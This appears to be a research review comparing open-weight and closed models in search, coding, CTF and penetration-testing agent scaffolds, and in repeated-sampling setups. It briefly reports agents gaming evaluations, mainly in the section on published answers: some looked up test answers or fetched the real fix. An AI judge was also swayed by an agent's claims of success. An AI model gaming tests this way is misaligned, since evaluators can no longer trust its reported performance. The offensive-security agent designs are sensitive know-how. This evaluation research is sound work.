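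Wang and colleagues measured the effect of web search by turning it off in Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight research agent from Alibaba. Search raised the agent's score from 15.4% to 24.8% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and from 28.5% to 40.6% on MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 medical exam questions with ten options each. The general Qwen model that Alibaba built the agent from scored 12.8% and 21.8% on the two sets, so search added more than the agent's special training did on both.

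### Open and closed models in one search scaffold

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran seven open-weight and four closed models in the same search scaffold. On HLE, the open models' advantage was much smaller in these tests than in Moonshot's figures. Tools raised pass@4 by 9.0 points for Kimi K2.6 and by 8.0 points for Seed 2.0, a closed model from ByteDance.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. Tools raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@4 on it from 20.4% to 69.8% and MiniMax M2.5's from 44.5% to 73.0%. MiniMax M2.5 could produce almost half of the answers without opening a page, so its score with tools partly reflects information learned in training.

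Search can also lower models' scores. The researchers gave six open-weight models a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the correct answer. The models' average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. The models' behavior in ordinary searches may explain the drop. More than half of their queries came from their own guesses instead of from pages they had read, and when a search returned supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

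To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model scored above 2% on them without tools, so almost all of each model's score with tools is a gain from using them. With tools, the closed models scored between 40.0% and 43.2%, and the open-weight models between 28.0% and 38.3%. The closed models gained more, so the average gap between the two groups grew from at most 2 points to about 9.

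The shared scaffold may have contributed to this result, because it did not free up space when a model's context window filled. Kimi K2.6 scored 62.4% on BrowseComp in that scaffold and 83.2% in Moonshot's, which discards old material. GPT-5.4 lost about half as much, scoring 72.1% in the shared scaffold against a published 82.7%. This limitation may matter less for newer open models. Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window, scored 90.4% without context management and 91.2% with it.

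### Research agents on BrowseComp and GAIA

Open-weight models improved quickly on BrowseComp. In November 2025, an open research agent described in *MiroThinker* (2025) scored 47.1% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 60.2%, while OpenAI's closed ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had scored 91.2%, slightly above the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol (90.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (88.0%). These scores have no matching results without tools, and they reflect improvements in both models and scaffolds.

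GAIA tests a broader kind of assistance, with 466 tasks that combine web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. *MiroThinker* reported 81.9%, 6.2 points above the open-weight MiniMax-M2. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), the later H1 system scored 88.5%, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5.

The most careful scaffold comparison on GAIA tested only closed models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 139 tasks from the two easier levels, with three attempts per task. The first scaffold was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also used. The second had the model write a full plan before using any tools. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. Starace registered four predictions before the experiment.

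| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| For at least one model, the choice of scaffold changes the Level 1 score by 10 points or more | Confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by 23 points |
| Stronger models depend less on the scaffold | Rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 varied most at Level 2, by 28 points |
| The three-role scaffold beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | At Level 2, clear only for the Claude models |
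| Planning first helps most on tasks with attached documents | Rejected. One of ten comparisons supported it, and that one disappeared after the removal of faulty runs |

The 28-point figure excludes runs that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than the division of work. The results weaken the idea that only weak models need a good scaffold, but they do not show how the choice of scaffold would affect open-weight models.

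### Extra reading for coding and security agents

A model that leads on a benchmark with research tools can still trail on coding and cyber tasks. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Moonshot measured 44.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 41.7% for GPT-5, both with tools. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both models, Kimi scored lower than GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified (56.2% vs. 63.0%) and Cybench (40.0% vs. 73.5%).

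The evidence on how browsing affects coding performance is indirect. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents across its tests most often used the internet to install software packages. On security tasks, they also read documentation and looked up known factors of large numbers. CAISI has since decided to run its coding tests fully offline, which makes sense only if most of the tasks can be solved without the web.

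*CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieval directly on security tasks. It gives an existing CTF agent a searchable collection of 1,298 write-ups of how people solved earlier competition tasks. The agent has a planner that hands pieces of work to helpers. Before a helper starts, the system turns its assignment into a query, retrieves documents and checks that they are relevant. It then writes a short hint and checks that the documents support it. If either check fails, the system tries again, often with a reworded query. This is more flexible than retrieving once, but the agent cannot search beyond the collection.

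The table shows the share of 200 CTF tasks that each model solved with the standard version of the system.

| Model | Weights | Without the collection | With the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | 3.0% | 2.0% |

A version that also linked related concepts in a graph raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 22.0%, the best result in the study, but the cost per solved task rose from $0.52 to $0.86. Claude's gain was six tasks, and DeepSeek V3's loss was two. A score near 20% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so all of these score changes could be due to chance.

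The choice of material may also matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks with a collection of general code examples and 15.5% when the system could search all of the collections together, both less than with no collection. Shao and colleagues designed the system to avoid distracting the agent with poor material, but these results suggest it did not always succeed. DeepSeek V3 solved so few tasks in either condition that the experiment provides little evidence about stronger open-weight models.

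### Published answers and the gain that survives

An agent with web access may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. Shao and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out all write-ups from the competition series that supplied their test tasks. On the open web, evaluators have to block sites or inspect what the agent read.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on HLE when Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets, and 51.3% without the block. Tools raised the score by 21.0 points with the block and 27.4 points without it, so about three quarters of the gain remained when the site was blocked. The share of the gain that doesn't depend on finding the test questions online may be lower, since copies can exist on other sites.

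Wang and colleagues looked for leaks page by page. They flagged links to sites that host test sets or exam questions, measured how much of a question's text appeared on each page, and had another model judge whether the page gave the answer. On one hand-checked set, the model judge found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

Leaked answers affected some tests much more than others. On the HLE medical questions, search gave Tongyi DeepResearch 14 more correct answers, a gain of 9.4 points, and the detector found the answer on a visited page for only three questions. Even if the agent would have missed all three without the leak, 7.4 points of the gain would remain. Wang and colleagues estimated a higher inflation of up to 4%, which would leave about 5 points. On MedXpertQA, known leaks could explain less than 1 of the 12 points gained. But on MedMCQA, an older exam set, the agent found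 leaked answers to about a quarter of the questions, enough to account for its entire 15-point gain.

How common the problem is in coding and security tests depends on the models and the setup. Hamin and Edelman report that successful lookups of this kind occurred in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. CAISI traced the Cybench cases to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and found none among the DeepSeek and Qwen models it had tested. In the runs that Liu and Han discarded, however, newer DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix most of the time.

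To find such cases, CAISI has several AI models compare each transcript with the intended solution, and people review the attempts the models flag. It also states the rules more clearly in its prompts. For security tests, it now allows package installation and access to a short list of approved sites. CAISI acknowledges that full internet access can be the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum capability. Restricting access makes models easier to compare, but it may understate what an open-weight model can do for a user who sets no such limits.

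## Capture-the-flag and penetration-testing experiments

Security scaffolds have produced some of the largest measured gains in open-weight models. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B solved 3 of 33 tasks in a simple agent and 15 in a specialised one. But specialised scaffolds do not always perform much better than ordinary coding agents. In one direct comparison, the advantage was only 5 to 10 percentage points, and all the models tested were closed.

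### What a security scaffold adds

Security scaffolds typically have a coding scaffold's shell and file access, plus support for interactive programs, a way to plan, a longer memory and specialist tools.

Scaffolds that run one command at a time handle interactive programs poorly. A debugger, for example, pauses another program so the user can inspect it, then waits for instructions. A simple scaffold shows the model no output until a command finishes, so the debugger waits until the scaffold stops it. A scaffold with interactive support keeps the debugger open so the model can send it another instruction, even several turns later.

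Planning and memory matter more in a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, than in a short exercise. The agent has to survey the system, choose among possible weaknesses and sometimes abandon an approach that looked promising. A password found at step 5 may not be useful until step 60, and by then it may have dropped out of the model's input. Some scaffolds therefore record such findings in a separate database. Others have one copy of the model plan and other copies carry out the individual tasks.

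Specialist tools include network scanners, programs for analysing compiled software, and collections of notes about known vulnerabilities. The notes give the model knowledge as well as abilities, so it is harder to tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent loop or from better notes.

### Capture-the-flag agents in 2024

For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Their agent wrote a short reflection and a status update before each command, but kept only its last three responses and their results in memory. Four closed models solved tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 11 minutes, but none of the open-weight models matched that.

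Zhang and colleagues also tried different scaffolds, but only with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One variant dropped the reflection and status update, another gave the model a terminal that could handle interactive programs, and a third added web search. Claude did better with the interactive terminal and with web search than with the standard agent, while GPT-4o did worse with both. This is an early sign that extra tools do not help every model, but the experiment does not show how they would have affected the Llama models.

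Researchers also often use InterCode-CTF, which has 100 tasks from a competition for high school students, and NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 harder tasks from New York University's annual competition. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that NYU CTF Bench ranks agents against 1,176 human teams.

*Interactive Tools Substantially Assist LM Agents in Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Abramovich, Udeshi et al., 2025) describes EnIGMA, an agent built by adding a debugger and a server-connection tool to SWE-agent. EnIGMA solved 72% of InterCode-CTF. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov et al. at the research group Palisade reached 95% with a simpler agent that used ordinary command-line tools, planned before acting, and could attempt a task more than once. The extra attempts make the comparison uneven, and both scores came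 from closed models, but the result still weakened the case for elaborate scaffolds on easy tasks.

### Seven models in one scaffold

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, ran seven models in D-CIPHER, the planner-and-helpers agent that CRAKEN extended with a collection of write-ups. They used 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, chosen to vary in difficulty. The costs are the averages they report.

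| Model | Weights | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 76% | $1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 64% | $0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 48% | $0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 40% | $0.77 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 28% | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 22% | $0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 8% | $0.14 |

All three open-weight models scored lower than all four closed ones. Qwen solved only three more tasks than DeepSeek, a difference well within the noise for a set this small. DeepSeek cost about 1/58 as much as Claude, so a user could run many more attempts with it for the same money.

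The experiment used only one scaffold, so it cannot measure how much a scaffold helps. An AI judge compared the failed runs with expert solutions and most often blamed a lack of security knowledge, followed by trouble turning a known weakness into a working solution. Mistakes in dividing the work between the planner and its helpers were among the least common causes. If the judge was right, organising the helpers better would have helped the open-weight models little, while a source of security knowledge might have helped more.

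Shao and colleagues also varied three settings, but only for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1: temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices; top-p, which restricts those choices to the more probable words; and the maximum length of a response. They report that Claude did best at a temperature of 1.0, solving 38 tasks, but their breakdown by type of task adds up to 33 both at that temperature and at one near zero. The text and the breakdown are also inconsistent about whether Claude did best with a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. The study is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing these settings, especially for open-weight models.

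### Improving a Qwen agent with eight GPU-hours

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much a user could improve a security agent on a small budget. They started with the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the agent published with NYU CTF Bench and removed the command that let it give up. They then tried five ways to improve the agent.

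| Method | What changes | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent restarts a task until it finds the flag or runs out of attempts | no |
| More turns | Each attempt can last longer | no |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its failed attempt and adds advice to the next prompt | no |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the agent's sequence of steps, guided by scores on practice tasks | no |
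| Self-training | The model trains on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | yes |

The rules excluded outside help, such as a stronger model or published solutions. Wei and colleagues set aside 54 InterCode-CTF tasks for practice and 36 for testing. With eight hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, they raised the agent's test score by more than 40% relative to its starting point. (A 40% relative gain would turn a score of 50% into 70%.)

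Some of the improvement needs no retraining. Raising the number of attempts from 1 to 10, or the turn limit from 10 to 30, increased scores on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, although each further increase helped less. More turns did not always help, because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

These methods work well in security because success is usually obvious, so the agent can identify its good attempts without a human. On many real targets, however, failed attempts can have lasting effects. A live service may lock an account after several failed logins, whereas a task on the agent's own machine can restart from the same state. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt when a target can't be reset. Workflow refinement and self-training are still possible because they take place beforehand, on practice tasks.

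The test set was small and at high school level, so the 40% figure may not hold for harder work. But a real user would have no reason to refuse outside help. A developer who tests an open-weight model only once, in a fixed agent, would miss both sources of improvement.

### From finding flags to controlling machines

AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, is closer to professional work than most CTF tests. It has 22 teaching exercises and 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities documented between 2014 and 2024. The agent still looks for a flag, and its instructions often contain hints about where to start.

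Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, argue that such hints make agents look better than they are. Their test, TermiBench, has 510 simulated machines, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent receives only a range of network addresses and succeeds only if it gains control of a machine's command line.

Mai and colleagues also built an agent, TermiAgent, with two main additions. It stores its findings in a tree and shows the model only the parts relevant to the next decision. It also has a library of more than 2,400 ready-made tools for known vulnerabilities. They compared TermiAgent with two older security agents, VulnBot and PentestGPT, and with the simple agent that comes with AutoPenBench. Each model had five attempts per task, and the table shows how many of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks it solved at least once.

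| Scaffold | GPT-5 (closed) | DeepSeek-V3 (open) | Qwen3-30B (open) | Qwen3-8B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in agent | 22 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| PentestGPT | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| VulnBot | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| TermiAgent | 11 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

These are rare results from running open and closed models in the same security scaffolds. GPT-5 solved 12 more tasks than DeepSeek-V3 in the built-in agent but 4 fewer in TermiAgent. By the measure used for the coding experiments, the gap shifted 48 points in DeepSeek-V3's favor, but about two thirds of that shift came from GPT-5 solving fewer tasks. With each model in its best scaffold, GPT-5 still led by 22 tasks to 15.

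Mai and colleagues suggest an explanation for each extreme. GPT-5's training data probably extended to about the time AutoPenBench's official solutions appeared, and those solutions used the built-in agent. GPT-5's score of 22 may therefore come partly from memorized solutions. VulnBot was designed around weaker models and apparently held GPT-5 back because it could not properly process the model's longer, more complex commands.

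Removing the hints from AutoPenBench cut TermiAgent's score from 15 to 8 with DeepSeek and from 15 to 10 with Qwen3-30B. VulnBot's score fell from 9 to 3 with DeepSeek and from 7 to 2 with Qwen3-30B.

On 230 of the TermiBench machines, the differences between scaffolds were far larger. TermiAgent took control of 128 with DeepSeek-V3, 118 with Qwen3-30B and 91 with GPT-5. VulnBot managed at most 15 with any of the models, and PentestGPT managed none. TermiAgent also took control of 137 machines with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, and 67 with a version less than half that size.

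When a 4-billion-parameter model does better than GPT-5, the scaffold probably determines many of the important choices. Mai and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them from the Qwen3-30B agent. Without the packaged public tools, the agent succeeded on 83 machines, down from 118. When it put its entire record into the model's input instead of selecting from it, it failed on 79 of the 118 machines where it had succeeded. The losses were heaviest on machines with eight services, where the agent had the most to keep track of.

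The gain may be smaller elsewhere because Mai and colleagues designed both the test and the winning agent. They also drew the test's vulnerabilities and the packaged tools from public records of the same decade. The experiment shows that a small open-weight model can recognise a documented weakness and pick a suitable tool for it, but it provides little evidence about whether such a model can find new weaknesses.

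### Fine-tuning and supplied knowledge

*xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher AutoPenBench score for an open-weight model, but most of the gain came from training. The system uses VulnBot's three stages of surveying, scanning and exploiting, with a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on penetration-testing material. The fine-tuned model solved 24 of the 33 tasks (72.7%), while the original Qwen3-32B solved 10 (30.3%). This 42-point difference measures the effect of fine-tuning and provides little evidence about the scaffold.

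The scaffold's contribution is easier to judge from the results for two larger Llama models, which were scored on the intermediate steps of AutoPenBench. A step counts if the agent completed it in any of five runs.

| Model | Without VulnBot | In VulnBot | In PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.8% | 59.5% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |

VulnBot added 15 to 20 points, while models scored lower with PentestGPT than with no specialised framework. Llama 3.1 405B solved 10 whole tasks with VulnBot and 3 with PentestGPT. The Qwen models' step scores are not comparable with those in this table because Phung and colleagues divided them by a larger number of steps.

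The fine-tuned model also did well on six vulnerable machines from a second test. Adding a searchable knowledge collection raised its score on most of them, and it completed every step on two. The untuned model gained less from the collection and, even with it, completed only 13% of the steps on one machine and 25% on another. These results call for some caution because the machines came from VulnHub, and the training data included solution write-ups from that site. Phung and colleagues say they kept the training and test material separate.

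In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source security agents on 50 documented web vulnerabilities to isolate the effect of supplied knowledge. All five agents ran the closed model Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent first had to identify the vulnerability. If it failed, the testers gave it the answer before the second stage, so that an early mistake would not hide its ability to complete that stage.

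Without a knowledge collection, the agents identified 48% to 58% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 48% to 66%. With a collection of verified examples, they identified 84% to 90% and exploited 62% to 90%. CRAKEN's write-ups added only one or two points for the Claude models on CTF tasks, probably because CTF authors design new puzzles, whereas notes on a documented vulnerability apply directly to another copy of it. The scaffold still mattered, since the exploitation rates of five agents with the same model and notes differed by up to 28 points. Open-weight models with larger gaps in their knowledge might gain even more from such notes, but the experiment did not include any.

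### Do better models make security scaffolds unnecessary?

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many security scaffolds solved temporary problems. For example, a module that summarises old output is less useful once a model can read a million tokens. They tested five older scaffolds on XBOW, a set of 104 web security tasks with hidden flags. The scaffolds scored 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The study tested only closed models.

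Deng and colleagues describe this as a convergence, because the best scaffold's relative lead over the worst fell from 44% to 22.5%. The lead in percentage points fell much less, from 12 to 9. When they later ran four of the five scaffolds with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, scores ranged from 50% to 61%, an 11-point gap. Newer models clearly raised every score, but there is only weak evidence that they made the choice of scaffold less important.

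The same researchers read 200 records of failed runs to see which problems remained. In 42%, the agent had a sensible idea but lacked a tool, misused one or did not know enough to carry the idea out. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but lost track of earlier findings, settled on one approach too soon or kept gathering information without acting on it. Most failures on the short XBOW tasks were of the first kind, while most on GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines, were planning and memory failures.

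Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, tries to fix both problems. It describes 38 security tools to the model in a standard form, stores findings in a database, and rates the difficulty of each line of work:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 across the available options. *E* is confidence in the evidence so far, *C* is the share of the model's context window already used, and *S* is the success rate on that line of work. The agent goes back to gathering information if the rating is above 0.6 and proceeds if it is below 0.3. Between those thresholds, the model chooses.

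Suppose *H* and *E* are both 0.5, the input space is a quarter full and half of the agent's actions have worked. The difficulty rating is then 0.45. If the input space fills to three quarters and the success rate falls to 0.1, the rating rises to 0.63, and the agent stops to look for alternatives. If the rating stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops that option. This saves effort on dead ends, but the formula cannot distinguish a hopeless approach from one that needs an original idea. PentestGPT v2 failed on one machine for this reason, after abandoning an undocumented system that it had correctly identified as the target.

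Deng and colleagues added the parts one after another, using GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode throughout.

| Setup | XBOW tasks | Single machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + security tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty-based planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory database | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools helped most on short tasks and made no difference to the GOAD total, which is consistent with the failure analysis. The 85% is the best of three trials, which averaged 83%. Because each row builds on the one before, the table does not show how much planning or memory would have helped alone.

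### Plain coding agents on XBOW

A 31-point gain over a bare shell is less impressive if the realistic alternative is stronger than a bare shell. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) compared specialised security systems with a stronger baseline of ordinary coding agents with their default instructions. The researchers ran Codex, OpenCode and Pi twice each on all 104 XBOW tasks, using GPT-5 and a spending limit of $0.75 per task. They planted a new random flag before each attempt so that a model could not recite an old one.

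The next table combines their results with those of Deng and colleagues. The coding agents' scores are averages of two runs, and the scores for the older security scaffolds are ranges from worst to best.

| System | Designed for | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older security scaffolds | security | 40–49% | 50–61% |
| Pi | coding | 50.0% | not tested |
| OpenCode | coding | 53.4% | not tested |
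| Codex | coding | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| MAPTA | security | 76.9% | not reported |
| PentestGPT v2 | security | not reported | 85% |

With GPT-5, all three coding agents scored higher than all five older security scaffolds. The two newer security systems scored higher than Codex. MAPTA, which divides the work among three roles and checks each claimed success, beat Codex by 9.6 points. PentestGPT v2 beat Codex by 5.2 points, or by about 3 using its average score instead of its best trial.

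Much of the disagreement over elaborate designs comes from the choice of baseline. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, Codex scored 26 points more than the bare shell with the same generation of model, so a good general-purpose agent already provided most of the improvement credited to PentestGPT v2's specialized components. The choice of coding agent also mattered more than the remaining advantage of the security systems. Codex beat OpenCode by about 14 points and Pi by about 17, partly because it kept working longer on difficult tasks, but it cost more than twice as much per run.

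Security-specific instructions did not improve Codex. It solved 70 tasks in each of two runs with its default prompt, 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with a prompt that described the whole process. Both alternatives also cost more. Codex did much better with a stronger model, averaging 92.3% with GPT-5.5, 25 points more than with GPT-5. The spending limit was higher in the GPT-5.5 runs, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each.

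Specialised designs remained more cost-efficient, with MAPTA costing $0.21 per task compared with $0.27 for Codex with GPT-5. Codex could close the gap in coverage with a second run. Its two GPT-5 runs together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA's published total, and its two GPT-5.2 runs together solved 92, or 88.5%.

The measured advantages are approximate. Dhakal and colleagues took the scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT v2 from their developers' papers instead of rerunning the systems. They also had to repair about 40 of the tasks, so their version of XBOW differs slightly from the one others used. Chance also affects the scores, since Codex solved only 59 tasks in both GPT-5 runs and another 22 in just one. Such variation could easily explain PentestGPT v2's lead of a few points, but MAPTA's lead is harder to dismiss.

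Changing the flags also does not prevent a model from reproducing a memorised solution to a public task. He and colleagues cite CTFusion, which found 71 cases of memorisation in CTF tests and a 29% drop in success after removing them. They also cite PACEbench, in which every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web firewall. XBOW has no active defenders, so it cannot test whether specialised planning becomes more valuable against them.

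The small advantage over Codex may not apply to open-weight models. Dhakal and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models, and Codex is OpenAI's own agent. In Mai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 did best in the simplest agent, but the open models of 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen, did best in the most specialised one. Weaker models may need the notes, planning and memory that stronger ones can do without. Current open-weight models are much more capable than those Mai and colleagues tested, and may already behave more like GPT-5. Testing current models on XBOW, in both a plain coding agent and a security system, would answer the question more directly than any of these experiments.

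## Many attempts and ways to choose among them

Running an agent several times is one of the simplest things a scaffold can do, and low prices make it especially attractive with open-weight models. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open model fixed 15.9% of a set of software issues in one attempt and produced at least one correct fix for 56% within 250 attempts. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user has to pick out the correct fixes, and the selection methods tested so far on software tasks have often captured only about half of the possible gain.

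### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a particular task with probability *p* in a single attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 40% of the time, and at least one of 50 succeeds 92% of the time. Attempts are independent if each starts from the same state and has no access to the others. They differ only because the model's output is partly random.

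Testers don't know *p*, so they run *n* attempts and count the successes, *c*. They could put *c*/*n* into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the result is too low on average. The failure curve (1 − *p*)ᵏ bends upward, so errors in the estimate of *p* do not cancel out. The paper gives an unbiased estimator instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

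C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all failed. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, compared with 67% from the simple method.

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many tasks, and this average rises much more slowly than the formula for one task suggests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average of 27% of 128 maths problems per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems and extra attempts add little on the easy ones.

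Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the shape of the average curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that *k* attempts all fail is 1/(*k* + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% of tasks unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. On a single task with *p* = 0.5, by contrast, ten attempts cut the chance of failure to 0.1%. More generally, if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). A small *b* means that many tasks are nearly impossible and the solved share rises slowly. With *b* = 0.3, doubling the number of attempts removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures.

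The same mathematics can reduce the number of attempts needed for testing. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the measured success rates and use it to predict scores at larger values of *k*. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent *b* with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. A developer could use it before release to forecast the effect of a thousand attempts without running them all, but the forecast would depend on assumptions about tasks the model had not yet solved.

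### 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite

Brown and colleagues ran the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite in an open-source scaffold called Moatless Tools. With 250 attempts, each a complete agent run, the model scored 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43%.

Uneven difficulty had a large effect here too. If every issue had been equally hard, a model with a 15.9% success rate would have solved 58% of them within five attempts. DeepSeek solved 29.6% within five attempts and was still below 58% after 250.

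A user could not have obtained the 56% score by running the system, because Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the hidden tests. The closed system that scored 43% had to submit a single patch, and they didn't give it 250 attempts. Their result shows that the open model could write many more correct fixes than its single-attempt score suggested, but it is little evidence that the model had caught up with the closed system.

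Faulty tests are another concern, because when a model submits hundreds of patches, a wrong one is more likely to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch, but scores were similar after they removed those issues.

Repetition also can't create an ability that the model lacks. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small open-weight model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had less code in their training data, solved none with 10,000 attempts.

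On maths problems with no automatic check, the difficulty was choosing the correct answer. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from either method was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. A majority vote cannot pick out a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts.

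### Choosing a patch without the hidden tests

Finding a flag shows that an attempt succeeded, as in Wei and colleagues' tests of a Qwen security agent, so pass@k is close to what a user would get if the target allows repeated attempts. Software fixes have no such signal, because the scaffold must choose a patch before the hidden tests run. The scaffold therefore needs a verifier, which can be a set of tests it writes, a model that judges the attempts, or both.

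Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a model to score attempts. They built 2,438 software tasks with working environments and tests, and fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved from 7.0% to 20.6%. They then trained a second copy of the Qwen model on 2,636 recorded runs, half successful and half not, to predict whether a run had solved its task by outputting "yes" or "no". A run's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When the scaffold submitted the highest-scoring of 16 attempts, the share of tasks solved rose to 32.0%, compared with the 42.8% it would have reached by always picking a successful attempt when there was one.

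*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar judge with a verifier that runs tests. A test-writing agent examines the project and writes ten tests for the reported bug. The scaffold keeps the patches that do best on the project's existing tests and ranks them by how many of the new tests they pass. The model scored 34.4% with a single attempt. With 26 attempts to choose from, its score levelled off at 43.7% using the test-running verifier and 42.8% using the judge.

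The tests and the judge failed for different reasons. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, or contained errors that made even the human fix fail. A few were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. The judge could separate patches more finely, but it relied heavily on the record of the agent's work. Its selections scored 37.6% when it saw only the patch. In one failed run, the passages it gave the most attention included the agent's statements that the fix worked.

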